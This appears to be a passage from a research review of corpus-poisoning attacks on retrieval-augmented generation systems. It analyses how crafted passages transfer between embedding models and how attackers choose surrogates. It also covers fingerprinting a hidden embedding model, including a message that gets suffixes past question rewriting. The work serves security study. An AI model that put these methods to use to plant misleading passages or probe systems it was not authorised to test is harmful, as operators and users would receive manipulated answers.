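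The low transfer between unrelated models is surprising, given research suggesting that models are becoming more alike. Huh and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks converge on similar representations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to text and translate vectors from one embedding model into those of another without any text that both models have embedded.

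The experiments above rule out complete convergence between models, at least for crafted text. Rotation leaves the angles between vectors unchanged, so if one model's vectors were a rotated copy of another's for every possible text, both models would rank all passages identically and every attack would transfer.

Caspari and colleagues (2024) compared embedding models for RAG on ordinary text and found that their representations were similar overall, but that the passages they retrieved had low and variable overlap when k was small. Both can be true because overall similarity is measured across a whole collection, most of which is irrelevant to any given question, whereas the top k results depend on small differences between a few closely scored passages.

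For example, suppose the three best passages under model A score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and ten others score between 0.78 and 0.80. If model B's scores differ from A's by at most 0.03, the models agree closely by most standards. But B could still score the first three at 0.79 or less and three of the others at 0.81, so its top three would share no passages with A's.

Embedding models probably differ more on crafted text than on ordinary text. Their training on ordinary writing is a reason to expect them to score it similarly, but nothing in that training makes them score a string of loosely connected words similarly. An optimizer also selects its string because one model scores it unusually high. Evidence that models converge on ordinary text is therefore a weak reason to expect gradient-crafted passages to transfer. It is a stronger reason to expect transfer from attacks like Qian's, which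 use readable, relevant text.

### How Contriever distorts the results

Shao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Qian all used Contriever or a version of it, as did Zhong and colleagues before them. The following table shows how unusual Contriever is. For each model, it gives the share of new questions for which text that Ben-Tov and Sharif crafted for that model reached its top 10.

| Model | Similarity measure | One passage, one subject | Ten passages, one subject | 100 passages, any question |
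|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

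A single crafted passage was retrieved for nearly every question on a subject with Contriever, but for only one question in eight with MiniLM, the default embedding model in Open WebUI.

Part of the reason is that Contriever ranks by dot product, which rewards a vector's length as well as its alignment with the query. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples, a question about a fictional cowboy's horse has a similarity of 2.36 with itself under Contriever-MS. The best legitimate passage scores 1.97, and the planted one scores 4.29. Under cosine similarity, no passage could score higher than the question does with itself, because that score is already the maximum of 1.

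The similarity measure doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Excluding the two versions of Contriever, the dot-product models in the table average 27% for one passage and one subject, and the cosine models average 26%. The two MPNet models, which share a base, do differ as expected, with 25% for the dot-product version and 5% for the cosine version. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why the attack can produce such long vectors on Contriever but not on mMPNet.

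Ben-Tov and Sharif also point to the shape of the embedding space. Under E5, even unrelated texts score fairly high with each other, so the vectors crowd into one region and a single passage can lie close to many questions. MiniLM spreads its vectors more evenly. Among the models that use cosine similarity, those with more crowded spaces tended to be easier to attack, but Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a correlation, not a proven cause.

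Contriever's weakness means that text built for other models works against it unusually often. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, text built on SimCSE did 30% as well on Contriever as Contriever's own text did, while text built on Contriever did only 12% as well on SimCSE. Someone who saw only the first result would think transfer between these two models is fairly good.

Qian's results start from a high baseline of 84.6% on Contriever because the text was optimized against that model. The drop to 64.7% on other models combines two effects: the text was not built for them, and they may be harder to attack in general. Separating these effects requires comparing transferred text with text built for the target model itself. The tables from Shao and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues allow this comparison.

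Even text crafted for a robust model may rarely succeed against it. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how well an attacker would do by planting 100 passages whose vectors exactly matched their target centroids. On MiniLM, these passages would reach the top 10 for only 1.3% of general search questions, so it would be surprising if text crafted for another model did better.

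## Which stand-in model would an attacker use?

An attacker who doesn't know a system's embedding model must prepare the planted text on another model, called a surrogate. Text crafted on one model often fails on unrelated ones, so the choice of surrogate can decide whether the attack works. An attacker who can't see what the system retrieves can only pick from existing models. One who can see which documents it retrieves can train a surrogate to imitate its embedding model, and one who suspects that the system uses a particular commercial model can pay to embed text with that model.

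### Picking one existing model

The obvious choice for a blind attacker is MiniLM, the most downloaded open model. It is the open model most likely to match the hidden retriever exactly, but a match would help the attacker less with MiniLM than with most other models. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that even text crafted for MiniLM often fails against it.

An attacker with some hint about the target can instead pick a model from the same family as the likely one. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that most transfer happens within families, and Qian gives a milder example. Text prepared on Contriever reached the top 10 for 72.8% of questions on Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever and 61.4% on ColBERTv2, which stores a vector for every word fragment instead of one per passage. Qian attributes the difference to architecture, since Contriever is built like Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever. That may be right,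 but the gap is only 11 points, and some retrievers are easier to attack than others.

### Averaging over several models

A blind attacker doesn't have to bet on one model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, assume a blind attacker and optimize text against three models at once: bge-small-en-v1.5, MiniLM and Contriever. For a planted text p and a question q, the attacker tries to maximize the average similarity

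$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\big(E_j(p),E_j(q)\big)$$

where E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the three models. Suppose one draft scores 0.95, 0.60 and 0.60, and another scores 0.80 on all three. The averages are 0.72 and 0.80, so the attacker keeps the second draft. If legitimate passages score 0.75, the first draft would win on one model and the second on all three. Averaging thus penalizes wording that exploits a quirk of a single model, and what survives has a better chance on a model outside the group.

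Hu and colleagues fine-tune a small language model to write the texts instead of optimizing each one separately. They reward the model for similarity to the question, for words shared with the question, and for getting another language model to repeat the false answer. They also reward fluent text that still works after the user rephrases the question or the system splits the document. Each text is at most 40 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and the attacker plants one per question. In the main test, on questions about the Harry Potter books, the system gave the attacker's false answer 88% of the time.

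Hu and colleagues repeated the training with each of the three models alone to see what the ensemble contributed. A single surrogate mainly helped against systems that used the same model. The ensemble raised success against all three of its members and three other retrievers: e5-base-v2, the keyword-search method BM25, and an open-source engine that combines search methods. Each of the six retrievers returned nearly all of the ensemble's texts.

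This is good evidence that an ensemble beats a single guess, but weaker evidence about unknown embedding models. BM25 isn't an embedding model, and the reward for shared words comes from its formula, so the attack had in effect trained against BM25. The same reward probably helped on the combined engine. Only e5-base-v2 tests the attack on an embedding model without this advantage, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an E5 model was one of the easier targets among models that rank by cosine similarity.

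Much of the attack's success also doesn't depend on any surrogate. When Hu and colleagues dropped all the retrieval rewards, the system still retrieved 66% of the planted texts, versus 100% with the full method. The 34-point drop comes from removing both the ensemble and the reward for shared words, so the ensemble alone presumably accounts for less than that.

### Training a surrogate on retrieved documents

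An attacker who can query the system and see the documents it retrieves can train a surrogate to reproduce its choice of documents, rather than pick a model from a list. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Silent Saboteur*. Their attacker can read the stored documents and add new ones, but can't see inside the retriever. To collect training data, the attacker has the chatbot list the documents it retrieved instead of answering the question.

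Song and colleagues trained the surrogate in two rounds, starting from BERT. In the first, they used 6,837 search questions to train it to give the documents the system had returned higher scores than random ones. This produces a passable retriever, but random documents are so easy to reject that the surrogate learns little about the particular system.

The second round uses near misses, documents that the half-trained surrogate ranks in its top 20 but the real system leaves out of its top three. Song and colleagues trained the surrogate to score returned documents above near misses and near misses above random documents. They report that 20 training examples were enough for this round. The training also uses the order of the returned documents, which some applications don't preserve when they list their sources.

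The attack takes a document that ranks outside the top three and replaces about 3% to 5% of its words, until the surrogate scores it highly and a language model draws on it. The table shows how much the second round mattered when the target system used the embedding model Co-Condenser and the language model Llama 3 8B. Overlap is the share of the system's top three documents that are also in the surrogate's top three.

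| Questions | Surrogate training | Overlap | Planted document retrieved | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | First round only | 27% | 30% | 21% |
| Factual | Both rounds | 59% | 65% | 45% |
| Controversial topics | First round only | 48% | 36% | 22% |
| Controversial topics | Both rounds | 88% | 79% | 47% |

The second round roughly doubled both the overlap and the success of the attack. The attacker's documents all started outside the top three, so the retrieval figures reflect changes made with the surrogate's help. Overlap was higher on controversial topics, perhaps partly because that collection has about 2,000 documents instead of 8.8 million passages.

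Song and colleagues also tried planting a plain statement of the false answer, without using a surrogate. The system retrieved this statement for 84% of factual questions, more often than it retrieved the documents edited with the surrogate. It gave the false answer to 40% of the questions, compared with 45% when the surrogate was used. On controversial topics, the corresponding rates were 38% without the surrogate and 47% with it. The surrogate's main benefit in this experiment is therefore that it lets the attacker promote a document that reads naturally. Human judges rated the edited documents far more natural than injected instructions.

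A trained surrogate imitates the whole retrieval process, which gives it an advantage over even a correct guess of the model's name. If a reranker changes the order of the results, the training data reflects the change. Song and colleagues tested 50 questions on a system that used Co-Condenser to rerank keyword results and on one that combined keyword and embedding search. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time on both. With 50 questions, a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the test shows that the attack can work on these systems but not whether it is less effective against them.

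This method requires thousands of queries, which an operator might notice. Song and colleagues consider that number feasible, and suggest having a language model write artificial training pairs when an attacker can't send that many.

### Training a surrogate on leaked vectors

Vectors are better training data than lists of documents because each vector is the target model's exact output for a text. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, consider an attacker who obtains some documents and their vectors from a leaked database but can't query the model that produced them. They took an existing embedding model and trained a small extra layer to convert its vectors into the target's. The training penalized differences between the converted and real vectors. It also penalized differences between the two models' similarity scores for any two documents, which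 retrieval depends on.

With 8,000 leaked documents, the attack reconstructed private text from other leaked vectors about 77% as well as it would have with the real model. The choice of starting model made little difference, changing the results by less than 2%. For one of the three targets, starting from a different model worked better than starting from the target itself.

Huang and colleagues didn't test corpus poisoning. If their result held there too, an attacker with leaked vectors wouldn't need to know the model's family. But poisoning tolerates less error, because a planted passage that scores slightly too low isn't retrieved at all, while a slightly wrong vector can still yield roughly the right sentence.

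### Using a commercial model directly

An attacker who knows that the target is a commercial model can score drafts with vectors from the vendor's service instead of a surrogate. Chang and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models this way. They revised each draft without using gradients, keeping the changes that raised its score.

In *TROPT*, a software toolkit for this kind of text optimization, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) describe several ways to choose the changes. Random search tries replacements at random. Genetic algorithms keep a pool of drafts and recombine the best ones. The attacker can also use gradients from an open surrogate to find promising changes, then check them on the target. A poor surrogate then wastes some queries, but the final score still comes from the target.

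Using the toolkit, Ben-Tov and Sharif successfully attacked a proprietary OpenAI embedding model with a gradient-free method that other researchers had developed for jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training). They also point out that research on corpus poisoning has mostly used older, weaker optimizers. Published success rates may therefore understate what an attacker with a current optimizer could do.

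### Copying a commercial model

An attacker could instead train a local copy of the commercial model. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2025) replicated the retrieval effectiveness of two such models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, for under $300 each. They used 8.7 million questions and passages from MS MARCO to train versions of BERT to produce vectors that point in the same direction as the original's. For the larger copy of OpenAI's model, they estimate $88 for the vectors and $198 for 268 hours on a rented GPU.

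"Replicated" here means the copy finds relevant documents about as well as the original. Tamber and colleagues measured this with two standard scores, one for how well the top 10 results are ordered and one for the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 100. The table gives the first score, out of 100, for the larger copies when they embed both the questions and the passages.

| Model | Test collections | Original | Copy |
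|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Two based on MS MARCO | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Cohere | 17 others | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI | Two based on MS MARCO | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI | 17 others | 52.5 | 46.7 |

The copies score close to the originals on the kind of text they were trained on and about 11% lower on other text. The gap is much larger on some collections. For example, on a fact-checking collection, the copy of Cohere's model scored 70.7 and the original scored 89.0.

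Equal retrieval quality doesn't prove that an attack will transfer from the copy to the original. The two originals have almost identical averages on the 17 collections, 52.8 and 52.5, even though they are different models from different companies. Equally good retrievers can make different mistakes, and crafted text often depends on a mistake.

Tamber and colleagues ran a more relevant test in which the original embedded the questions and the copy embedded the passages. The average on the 17 collections was 47.3 for Cohere and 49.7 for OpenAI. The results would have been close to random if the copy's vectors had a different coordinate system, so the copy's vectors can largely stand in for the real ones. But this test, like the training, used ordinary text, not text optimized to exploit the copy's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues mention that an adversary might craft passages on a stolen model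 and expect them to work on the original, but they didn't test this. Researchers could do so with little effort by crafting passages on the copy, embedding them with the original, and comparing their ranks with those of unoptimized passages and of passages optimized on the original.

An attacker may get a better copy by starting from a model in the same family as the target. Tamber and colleagues found Cohere's model much easier to copy than OpenAI's. With 100,000 training examples, the smaller copy of Cohere's model scored 67.5 on the two MS MARCO collections, while the copy of OpenAI's model reached only 64.9 with four times as many. They suspect that Cohere's model, like the copies, derives from BERT, partly because Cohere publishes a BERT-style tokenizer, which splits text into fragments. This explanation seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that the starting model hardly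 matters. However, Tamber and colleagues compared two targets, not two starting models, so something else about OpenAI's model, such as its longer vectors, could explain the difference.

For most attackers, a copy is probably not worth making. At Chang and colleagues' lowest price of $0.21 per target question, the same $286 would pay for attacks on over 1,300 questions, all prepared on the real model. A copy makes more sense for an attacker who wants gradients, has very many targets, or doesn't want to send the vendor thousands of suspicious drafts.

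### Comparing surrogates by expected success

An attacker who can't identify the target has to weigh how common each model is against how well text carries over to it. If p(i) is the share of deployments that use model i, and T(s, i) is the success rate on model i of text prepared on surrogate s, then the expected success of s is

$$\sum_i p(i)\,T(s,i)$$

Suppose that three models have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All the numbers in this example are invented.

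| Surrogate | Model 1 (share 0.5) | Model 2 (share 0.3) | Model 3 (share 0.2) | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 |

For surrogate A, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58. The ensemble isn't the best choice against any one of the three models, but it has the highest expected success because it never does very badly.

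Better information about the target can put A ahead of the ensemble. If model 1's share rises to 0.7 and the other two models keep their proportions, A scores 0.71 and the ensemble 0.68. The two score equally when model 1's share is about 0.64. An attacker who learns that a company uses a tool whose operators mostly keep the default model may therefore do better with that model alone.

The ensemble also matters less to an attacker who can plant several texts. An attacker who plants one text built on A and another built on B succeeds if either works, so the success rate is at least 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 on the three models. The expected success rate is then at least 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the ensemble, provided that neither text makes the other less likely to work.

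Nobody has published the numbers needed to apply this rule in practice. An attacker would need each model's share of deployments similar to the target, not its share of downloads or requests. Private fine-tuned models would have to be included, although an attacker can't measure how well an attack transfers to a model that nobody outside the company can run.

The transfer rates would have to come from one attack, with the same kind of payload, corpus and cutoff for every pair of models. The table can't combine rates from different papers, because success may mean a place in the top 50 in one and a changed answer in another. Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests across nine models nearly meet these requirements for single surrogates, and Hu and colleagues' comparison nearly does so for one ensemble, but neither covers the commercial models that lead in gateway traffic. Nine candidates also allow 84 ensembles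 of three, and nobody has shown that Hu and colleagues' choice is the best.

The table would also need a row for text prepared without any surrogate. If the values in that row are nearly as high as the others, as they were for Wang and colleagues' documents on Contriever, the choice of surrogate hardly matters. They could even be higher, since optimizing a text for the wrong surrogate can make it rank worse on the target retriever.

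## Can querying a system reveal which embedding model it uses?

For an attacker who can query the system, fingerprinting the embedding model is a better option than relying on a surrogate. Raelijohn and colleagues published a method for doing this in July 2026, and Garra and colleagues published another, TellTail, that October. Neither method helps a blind attacker, and the two differ mainly in what the attacker has to know beforehand and what the system has to show.

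### Ruling out candidates one question at a time

The attacker in Raelijohn and colleagues' study has a copy of the documents the system searches and a list of candidate models. The system shows which documents it retrieved for a question, but not in what order. The attacker runs the same question on the copied documents with each candidate and compares the results using the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|S_v\cap S_c|}{|S_v\cup S_c|}$$

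Here S_v is the set of documents the system returned and S_c the set the candidate returned. If the system returns documents a, b and c and the candidate returns a, b and d, they share two of four distinct documents, so J is 0.5. Identical sets give 1. The attacker drops every candidate that scores below 1, however close the score, so the index only tests whether the sets are equal. The attacker keeps asking questions until one candidate remains.

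Raelijohn and colleagues tested this on 13 open models, including MiniLM, all-mpnet-base-v2, six E5 models and one Qwen model. The documents were about 7,400 passages from MS MARCO, and a small language model wrote 7,433 questions about them. When the system returned three documents, any one of 1,249 questions (17%) was enough to tell all 13 models apart. When it returned five, the number rose to 4,547 (61%), because longer lists are more likely to differ between models.

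With three documents, an attacker who picks these questions at random would therefore need about six, on average, to find one that identifies the model by itself. With five documents, the attacker would need fewer than two. The actual number of questions needed is lower, because a question that rules out only half the candidates still helps. Raelijohn and colleagues confirm that a few questions are usually enough.

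The questions don't have to make sense. Raelijohn and colleagues also wrote 11 strings of random characters, 11 instructions that ask nothing, and 11 questions about the system itself, such as who developed it. With three documents returned, all 33 inputs separated all the models. This is probably because no stored document matches such an input well, so tiny differences between the models decide which documents rank highest.

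They then repeated the test in AnythingLLM, an open-source application for chatting with one's own documents. The language model usually refused to answer the random strings, but the application had no similarity threshold set and still listed the retrieved documents. All 33 inputs again distinguished the embedding models. This shows that the method can work through a real application's interface, but the test was easy because it involved only three models (MiniLM, nomic-embed-text-v1 and e5-small), all from different families.

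### Where elimination can go wrong

The attacker needs the whole corpus because any document in it could be one of a candidate model's top three. An attacker can obtain the corpus if the service searches PubMed, but not if it searches a company's internal files. Even a public corpus must be embedded in full with every candidate. For the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Karpukhin and colleagues used, testing 13 candidates would require 273 million vectors.

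The attacker also has to split the documents the way the operator did. Raelijohn and colleagues didn't test what happens when the splits differ, but the elimination rule allows no errors, so using a different chunk size could easily lead the attacker to rule out the right model.

Rerankers pose a similar problem. A reranker can change which documents the system returns, so the results may differ from those of the right model run without a reranker. The attacker would then rule out that model along with the others. Raelijohn and colleagues conclude that the attack still works when the system has a reranker and the attacker's candidates don't. With three documents returned, the number of questions that separated the models rose from 1,249 to 1,860. But they compare reranked results with those of different models, and don't report how often the attack would keep the right one. An attacker could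 try each candidate with several rerankers, but five possible rerankers, plus the option of none, would turn 13 candidates into 78.

They also assume that the system's model is on the attacker's list. If it isn't, an attacker who stops when one candidate remains will name the wrong model. Asking more questions would expose the mistake, because the last candidate would eventually fail too, but the attacker still couldn't tell whether the model or the chunks were wrong.

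### Matching results without the corpus

TellTail doesn't need a copy of the corpus or a complete list of candidate models. Garra and colleagues tested it on retrieval systems that each used one of 53 embedding models. The attacker had access to 19 of these models. For the other 34, the correct answer was "unknown."

If the system shows the passages it retrieves, the attacker asks 20 ordinary questions and saves the returned passages in what Garra and colleagues call a proxy corpus. The attacker then searches this corpus for the same questions with each candidate embedding model. A candidate passes if it retrieves the same passages as the system for all 20 questions. If exactly one candidate passes, the attacker names it. If none passes, the attacker reports "unknown", and if several pass, the attacker doesn't choose between them.

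The right model should always pass if the system returns the embedding model's own top results. Suppose the model ranks passages a, b and c highest out of 8.8 million. They would also rank highest in any smaller collection that contains them, because removing other passages can't lower their rank. The proxy corpus is made up of the operator's own chunks, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the operator split the documents.

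Wrong models are hard to rule out when the questions are on unrelated subjects. Twenty such questions, with three passages each, produce a proxy corpus of at most 60 passages. Only three of them may concern the price of flights to Punta Cana, for example, and almost any model will retrieve those three for a question about it. If the system shows the order of its results, wrong models still fail to match them because they order the passages differently. Ten passages have about 3.6 million possible orders, and a single question with ten ordered results was enough for a correct verdict on all 53 systems. With 20 questions, two ordered results per question were enough.

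Without the order of the passages, an attacker asking unrelated questions reached the correct verdict on at most 58% of systems, even with 50 passages per question. Garra and colleagues therefore asked all 20 questions about one subject, the Harry Potter books. Many passages in the proxy corpus are then plausible results for several questions, and embedding models differ in which ones they rank highest. The success rate was 69.8% with three unordered passages per question and about 95% with five.

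A test on a smaller collection supports this explanation. The collection contained about 2,400 passages, all on medicine, so even passages retrieved for different questions competed with each other. An attacker who could see more than five unordered passages reached the correct verdict for every system using randomly chosen medical questions.

### Questions that work on only one model

If a system shows few passages or none, TellTail uses questions written for one candidate at a time. The attacker takes an ordinary question q and adds a suffix s of 30 tokens, chosen to move the question's vector toward a target z:

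$$s_R^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(R(q\,\Vert\,s),\,z_R\big)$$

R is the candidate model, and q‖s is the question followed by the suffix. The optimizer must not use words related to the target, because they would make the question work on other models too.

When passages are visible, the attacker optimizes each question toward the vector of a passage unrelated to the ordinary question. If the system returns that passage, the question counts as a match for the candidate model. The attacker tests each candidate with 20 questions, and the candidate passes if more than half match. Testing 19 candidates takes 380 optimized questions, plus 20 ordinary ones sent first to collect target passages. When systems returned three unordered passages per question, the verdict was correct for 94.3% of them, compared with 69.8% for the Harry Potter questions.

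The optimized questions work best with short result lists. A passage that the intended model ranks first might rank 40th under another model, so a list of three would include it only under the intended model. An unordered list of 50 would include it under both. An attacker who sees ten or more passages therefore does better with ordinary questions on a single subject, which also take 20 queries instead of 400.

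When a chatbot shows only its answer, one odd passage among the three it retrieves may not show up in that answer. Garra and colleagues therefore targeted a whole subject, using the average vector of ten short texts about Harry Potter. Their question asked the chatbot to describe the context it had received, then mentioned George Washington. If the system uses the intended model, all three passages should be about Harry Potter, and so should the answer. They used a language model to check whether the answer was about Harry Potter.

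On the intended model, an average of 90.4 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter, compared with 3.8 on other models. The verdict was correct for 92.5% of systems with ten questions per candidate (190 in total), and for more than 80% with two per candidate (38 in total).

The attacker has to know one subject that the stored documents cover, which is usually easy to guess from the application's purpose. The subject doesn't have to be Harry Potter. On the medical collection, Garra and colleagues steered questions about neurological disorders toward kidney disease and again got 92.5%, this time with 20 questions per candidate.

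### A test in Open WebUI

The 92.5% comes from a simplified system that passed each question to the retriever unchanged. Garra and colleagues also tested a local installation of Open WebUI with its default chunking and question rewriting, and they switched on its suggested reranker. The stored documents were the first Harry Potter novel and several computer science textbooks. The attacker saw only the answers and reached the correct verdict for 44 of the 53 models, or 83.0%.

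The attacker missed three of the 19 known models, mainly because of question rewriting. The language model that rewrites the question may drop a suffix that looks like nonsense. To prevent this, the attacker preceded each question with a message asking the application to pass the next message on unchanged, which helped but didn't always work. When the intended model was running, 96% of the optimized questions filled the top three results with passages from the novel without rewriting, compared with 84% with rewriting.

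With rewriting, 23 fewer of the 190 questions worked, and 18 of those losses were for the three models the attacker missed (nomic-modernbert and two Qwen3 models). For nomic-modernbert, only one of ten questions worked, down from nine. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was already hard to target, with only five working questions before rewriting.

Rewriting a question makes it less effective when more of the suffix is lost. When Garra and colleagues kept the first three quarters of the suffix, 75% of questions still filled the top three results with text from the novel. That fell to 35% with half the suffix and 2% with a quarter. An application that reduces every question to a few keywords would therefore probably stop these questions from working at all.

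Some applications do this, but many don't rewrite questions at all. *From Logs to Faults* (2026), a study of how to trace errors in RAG systems, describes five popular open-source ones. Quivr refines the user's question and Onyx turns it into several keyword queries, while RAGFlow, LightRAG and Verba don't rewrite it. The study picked these five partly for their different designs, so they don't show how common rewriting is among deployed systems.

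Reranking made almost no difference in Open WebUI. Garra and colleagues ran everything with and without the reranker and found 6,395 pairs of runs in which the same search query reached the retriever. In none of them did the reranker change whether the top three passages came entirely from the novel. For 71% of the optimized questions, all 100 passages the reranker received were from the novel when the intended model was running, so reordering them could not change the result. Aiming at a whole subject is therefore much more robust than checking for an exact match, which a reranker can break by swapping a single passage.

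The other six errors were false acceptances, in which the attacker named a known model although the system used an unknown one. Garra and colleagues suspect that the choice of documents caused them. With only two subjects stored, a suffix that merely moves the question away from algorithms makes the system retrieve text about Harry Potter. A corpus with many subjects may cause fewer such errors, but they didn't test one in Open WebUI.

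### How much of the success rate is identification?

Garra and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker correctly names a model on a list of known models, or answers "unknown" for a model that isn't on the list. Since 34 of the 53 models weren't on it, an attacker who always answered "unknown" without sending a query would be right 64% of the time.

The table shows the success rates alongside the number of known models the attacker identified.

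| What the attacker sees | Queries | Correct verdicts | Known models identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "unknown") | 0 | 34 of 53 (64%) | 0 of 19 |
| At least two ordered passages | 20 | 53 of 53 (100%) | 19 of 19 |
| Three unordered passages | 400 | 50 of 53 (94.3%) | Probably 18 of 19 |
| Only the answer, simplified system | 190 | 49 of 53 (92.5%) | 16 to 19 of 19 |
| Only the answer, Open WebUI | 190 | 44 of 53 (83.0%) | 16 of 19 |

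Garra and colleagues don't directly state the values in the last column for the third and fourth rows. With three unordered passages, the attacker made three errors. Two were probably the false acceptances they describe for this kind of interface, which would leave one missed model. With only the answer, the attacker made four errors, at least one of them on an unknown model, so it missed at most three known models.

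Even in Open WebUI, the method identified 84% of the 19 known models, so it clearly does more than answer "unknown". But the sample is small. If those models were drawn at random from all the models an attacker might know, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 94%.

Two of the weaker results are below the 64% baseline for always answering "unknown". Unrelated questions with unordered passages reach 58%. Garra and colleagues report roughly 60% for a single optimized question per candidate, which they describe as working reasonably well. The 60% could still include some correct identifications, which the baseline never produces, but the success rate alone doesn't show how many.

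An attacker also wants to know how far to trust a name once the method produces one. In Open WebUI, the attacker named the right model 16 times and a wrong one 6 times, so a name was correct in 73% of cases. This percentage depends on how many systems use a model from the attacker's list. If the list covered 80% of systems and the error rates stayed the same, a name would be right about

$$\frac{0.8\times 16/19}{0.8\times 16/19+0.2\times 6/34}\approx 95\%$$

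of the time. If it covered only 20%, the figure would be about 54%. Concentration in the market therefore helps even an attacker who can query the system, because a short list of popular models then covers most of the systems the attacker will meet.

The hardest models to identify matter less if few applications use them. The attacker correctly identified MiniLM and text-embedding-3-small, two of the most widely used models. An attacker who suspects MiniLM can test for it first with ten optimized questions and send the other 180 only if that test fails.

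### Confusion between related models

The most persistent error was mistaking nomic-v1 for its successor, nomic-v1.5. Questions optimized for nomic-v1.5 worked just as well on nomic-v1, which wasn't on the attacker's list. When the attacker saw only answers, nomic-v1 got the highest possible score as a match for nomic-v1.5, so any threshold that accepted a known model would also accept nomic-v1.

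Confusing nomic-v1 with nomic-v1.5 matters a great deal to a customer checking that a provider is running the promised version, but less to someone planning to poison the corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that crafted passages transfer mainly within families, and the two Nomic models get confused because optimized questions transfer from one to the other. An attacker who mistakes one for the other has probably still found a good surrogate, although Garra and colleagues didn't test planted passages on the two.

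They also saw gte-base mistaken for bge-base, but found no equally clear relationship between those two models. Neither mistake occurred with ordinary questions when enough passages were visible, so a customer checking a provider's claim should test under those conditions if possible.

Privately fine-tuned models raise the same issue. They can't be on an outsider's list of candidates, so the correct verdict by Garra and colleagues' measure is "unknown". For a private version of MiniLM, though, an attacker would learn more from the technically wrong verdict "MiniLM", because it identifies the right model family. The tests include many public relatives of the candidate models but no private versions, so we don't know which verdict an attacker would usually get. A test that requires results to match exactly would probably reject such a model, while one that uses optimized questions might accept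 it if the additional training was light.

### Systems the tests leave out

Only one of the 53 models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, was API-only. The attacker can't compute gradients on it, so Garra and colleagues used a version of their optimizer that needs only the vectors. This worked well even with rewriting in Open WebUI, where the top three results all came from the novel for nine of the ten questions. But with only one such model tested, it's unclear whether the method could tell text-embedding-3-small from text-embedding-3-large, or from Google's and Cohere's models. Raelijohn and colleagues tested only open models. Neither study includes Qwen3 Embedding 8B, the second most requested model on OpenRouter, and two smaller Qwen3 Embedding models were among the three models the attacker missed in Open WebUI.

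If the system shows its passages, adding a commercial model to the list is cheap, because the attacker has to embed only 20 questions and, with ten results per question, at most 200 passages. Optimized questions take more work because the optimizer has to send many drafts to the vendor. To limit the cost, Garra and colleagues blocked fewer topic words for OpenAI's model than for most of the others.

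Garra and colleagues gave both the hidden system and the attacker's copy the prefixes that each model's developers recommend, such as a label that marks a text as a query. Operators can also run a known model with a custom instruction, which Qwen's models allow. This could change the results enough for the right model to fail an exact match. Optimized questions might be less affected, since they only have to retrieve text on the right subject.

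Hybrid search is another gap, which Garra and colleagues leave for future work. It would undermine the argument that the right model always passes the proxy corpus test, since keyword matching would contribute some of the passages. The attacker could try to imitate the keyword matching, but methods such as BM25 weight each word by its rarity in the whole corpus, which the attacker can't learn from a few hundred passages. Suffixes of loosely connected words could also match unrelated documents by keyword.

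Neither study tested a live service run by someone else. Garra and colleagues limited their experiments to systems they controlled, and Raelijohn and colleagues used their own retrieval system and copy of AnythingLLM. A commercial service might limit how many questions an account can send or block accounts that send strange ones. In Open WebUI, the 190 questions took 380 messages, because a separate message before each question asked the system not to rewrite it. The documents could also change while the attacker was still asking questions. The 20 ordinary questions about one subject would be much harder to notice, but they only work if the service shows the passages it retrieves.

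### Identifying other parts of the system

An attacker has to know that a service uses retrieval before trying to fingerprint its retriever. *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents RAG-ID, a set of methods for detecting whether a service uses retrieval. The most accurate method asks the service a question, puts the same question to a language model without retrieval, and compares the two answers. If they are too different, the service probably used retrieval. Jiang and colleagues detected retrieval with over 80% accuracy in more than half of their test settings, without knowing the service's language model or its documents.

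RAG-ID can also be used to guess which of three document collections a service uses, with up to 67% accuracy (33% by chance), and which of six language models it uses, with up to 36% accuracy (17% by chance). It doesn't identify the embedding model. When Jiang and colleagues switched between four retrievers, detection accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for most language models. This makes the method reliable across retrievers, but it also suggests that the comparison reveals little about which retriever is running. Guessing the document collection could still help an attacker use Raelijohn and colleagues' method, which requires a copy of the documents.

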